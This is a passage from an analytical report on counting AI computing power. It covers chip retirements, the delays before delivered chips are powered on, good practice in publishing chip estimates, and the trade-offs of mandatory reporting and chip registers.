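Owners also retire chips that still work, usually to free space and electricity for faster ones. This has barely affected the total so far, because about 91 per cent of the computing power in the data was delivered in 2024 and 2025. Scrapping every older chip would have removed only 9 per cent. Many retired chips go to a second owner. A count based on sales includes such a chip once, but a count based on data centres can include it twice if nobody notices that the first owner has switched it off.

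Retirements would matter more if sales stopped growing. The many chips bought in 2025 and 2026 would eventually be retired without much larger later purchases to outweigh them, so a total that never subtracts old chips would become steadily less accurate.

### Chips waiting for power

Chips not yet switched on probably reduce the computing power in use much more than broken chips do. For its early 2025 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that chips enter use three months after they are sold. It had little evidence for this, but its later sales data fit the assumption well. They show that Nvidia had sold 3.1 million H100-equivalents of Hopper chips by the end of September 2024 and 3.9 million by the end of December. The earlier estimate, which started from data centres, put the number in operation at the end of the year at 3.0 million. Both estimates rely on Nvidia's revenue, so their agreement is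 better evidence for the delay than for the totals.

Even a short delay has a large effect when so much of the computing power is new. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year and chips take d months to start work, the share not yet running is:

1 − 2.6^(−d/12)

| Average delay | Share not yet running |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% |
| 2 months | 15% |
| 3 months | 21% |
| 6 months | 38% |

With 42 million H100-equivalents delivered by autumn 2026, a three-month delay would leave about 9 million of them waiting.

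The delay between shipping chips and using them appears to vary widely. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in late 2025 that the company was short of powered buildings rather than chips, and had chips in stock that it could not plug in. In 2026, unfinished generators delayed part of Amazon's Indiana site, and Broadcom's chief executive questioned whether customers would deploy their TPUs on time. But the largest cloud companies needed only about a month to start using Rubin that year.

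Waiting for power is a plausible cause of the longer delays. Excluding cooling and other equipment, the chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 total could draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Nvidia can deliver the chips for a large new site within months of an order, but a utility can take years to connect the site to the grid.

No company publishes how many of its chips are idle, so a world total for chips in use would be much less certain than one for chips delivered. It is better to publish the delivered total and state separately the assumed delay between delivery and use, so that readers can substitute a better estimate of the delay.

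### Publishing a count that others can check

Many of the errors in the public record would not have happened if the original figures had included the unit, stage, region and date. For example, "Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwells" is easy to misread. "Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell packages (6 million dies) outside China by 28 October 2025" includes all four details. Figures in H100-equivalents also need a number format.

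Ranges matter most where the evidence is weakest, but analysts are most likely to omit them there. In its January 2026 data, Epoch AI gave a range for every Nvidia chip but none for Trainium2, the chip whose estimated count turned out to be furthest from a company's own figure. Epoch AI wrote in a note beside the estimate that it was relatively confident Amazon had received more than 2 million. Amazon's figure a few days later was just over 1.4 million. For Huawei, Epoch AI gave ranges but warned readers not to take them too literally, which is more useful than giving no ranges.

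A change log lets readers tell whether an estimate changed because of new chips or new methods. Without Epoch AI's log, a reader who compared its Amazon totals from before and after March 2026 might have concluded that Amazon had scrapped a million chips. Old versions of the data are just as useful, because they let readers repeat the earlier calculations, which a log alone does not. Epoch AI still reports its abandoned estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2s in its notes, so others can learn from the error.

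Forecasts should stay in a separate column from counts, even after the period they cover has ended. Otherwise readers may mistake them for shipments, as Pilz and colleagues did with the 2023 forecasts for the H100.

Keeping one good source out of a model also helps, because the model can then be tested against it. Epoch AI can still test its Nvidia model against Huang's Blackwell total, but no longer against his Hopper total. For Trainium2, Epoch AI now uses Amazon's count as its main estimate, but it has kept its earlier model based on data centres, which does not fully incorporate that count. If Amazon publishes another total, Epoch AI can test the earlier model against it.

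### Mandatory reporting and chip registers

Governments could replace much of this estimation by requiring companies to report their computing power. The United States tried a limited version of this in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of any cluster above a threshold of 100 billion billion operations per second at one site. The order did not specify a number format, so the threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 51,000 at 8 bits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

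Reports on large clusters would have shown where the biggest concentrations of chips were and whether those chips were running. The reports would have left out smaller sites and most sites abroad, so they could not have been added up to a world total.

A simpler rule would require chip designers to report how many of each model they deliver. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD account for 96 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's revised data, so reports from these four American companies would cover almost everything outside China. The reports would settle most of the disagreements over price, product mix and dies that make outside estimates differ, but they would not show how many chips had failed or were waiting for power.

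Companies would object that unit counts reveal their prices. This concern is reasonable for a quarterly count of each model, but much less so for a total published a year later. A government could also keep the detailed reports confidential and publish only the sum for all companies.

A chip register would go further by recording each chip's serial number, owner and location, with an update whenever someone sold, moved or scrapped it. That would help establish what can't be worked out from sales figures, such as what happened to the roughly 50,000 Nvidia GPUs missing from Megaspeed's sites. It would also provide the first good data on how long chips last.

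The objections to a register are stronger. Keeping it accurate would be expensive for owners with hundreds of thousands of chips, and a list of the chips' locations would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. Smugglers would file false reports unless inspectors visited or the chips had built-in location checks. Nvidia has argued against building remote "kill switches" or hidden access into its chips because hackers could exploit them. A location check need not include either, but foreign buyers might suspect that it did. China is unlikely to give a foreign register any information about Huawei's chips.

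Epoch AI uses customs data to estimate where chips go, and finds that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. But customs records from different countries can contradict each other. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling is one possible explanation.

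Delayed unit counts from chip designers would provide most of a register's benefit for measuring the world's computing power, at a small part of the cost. The case for a register depends on export controls, for which the location of a particular chip matters more than the total.
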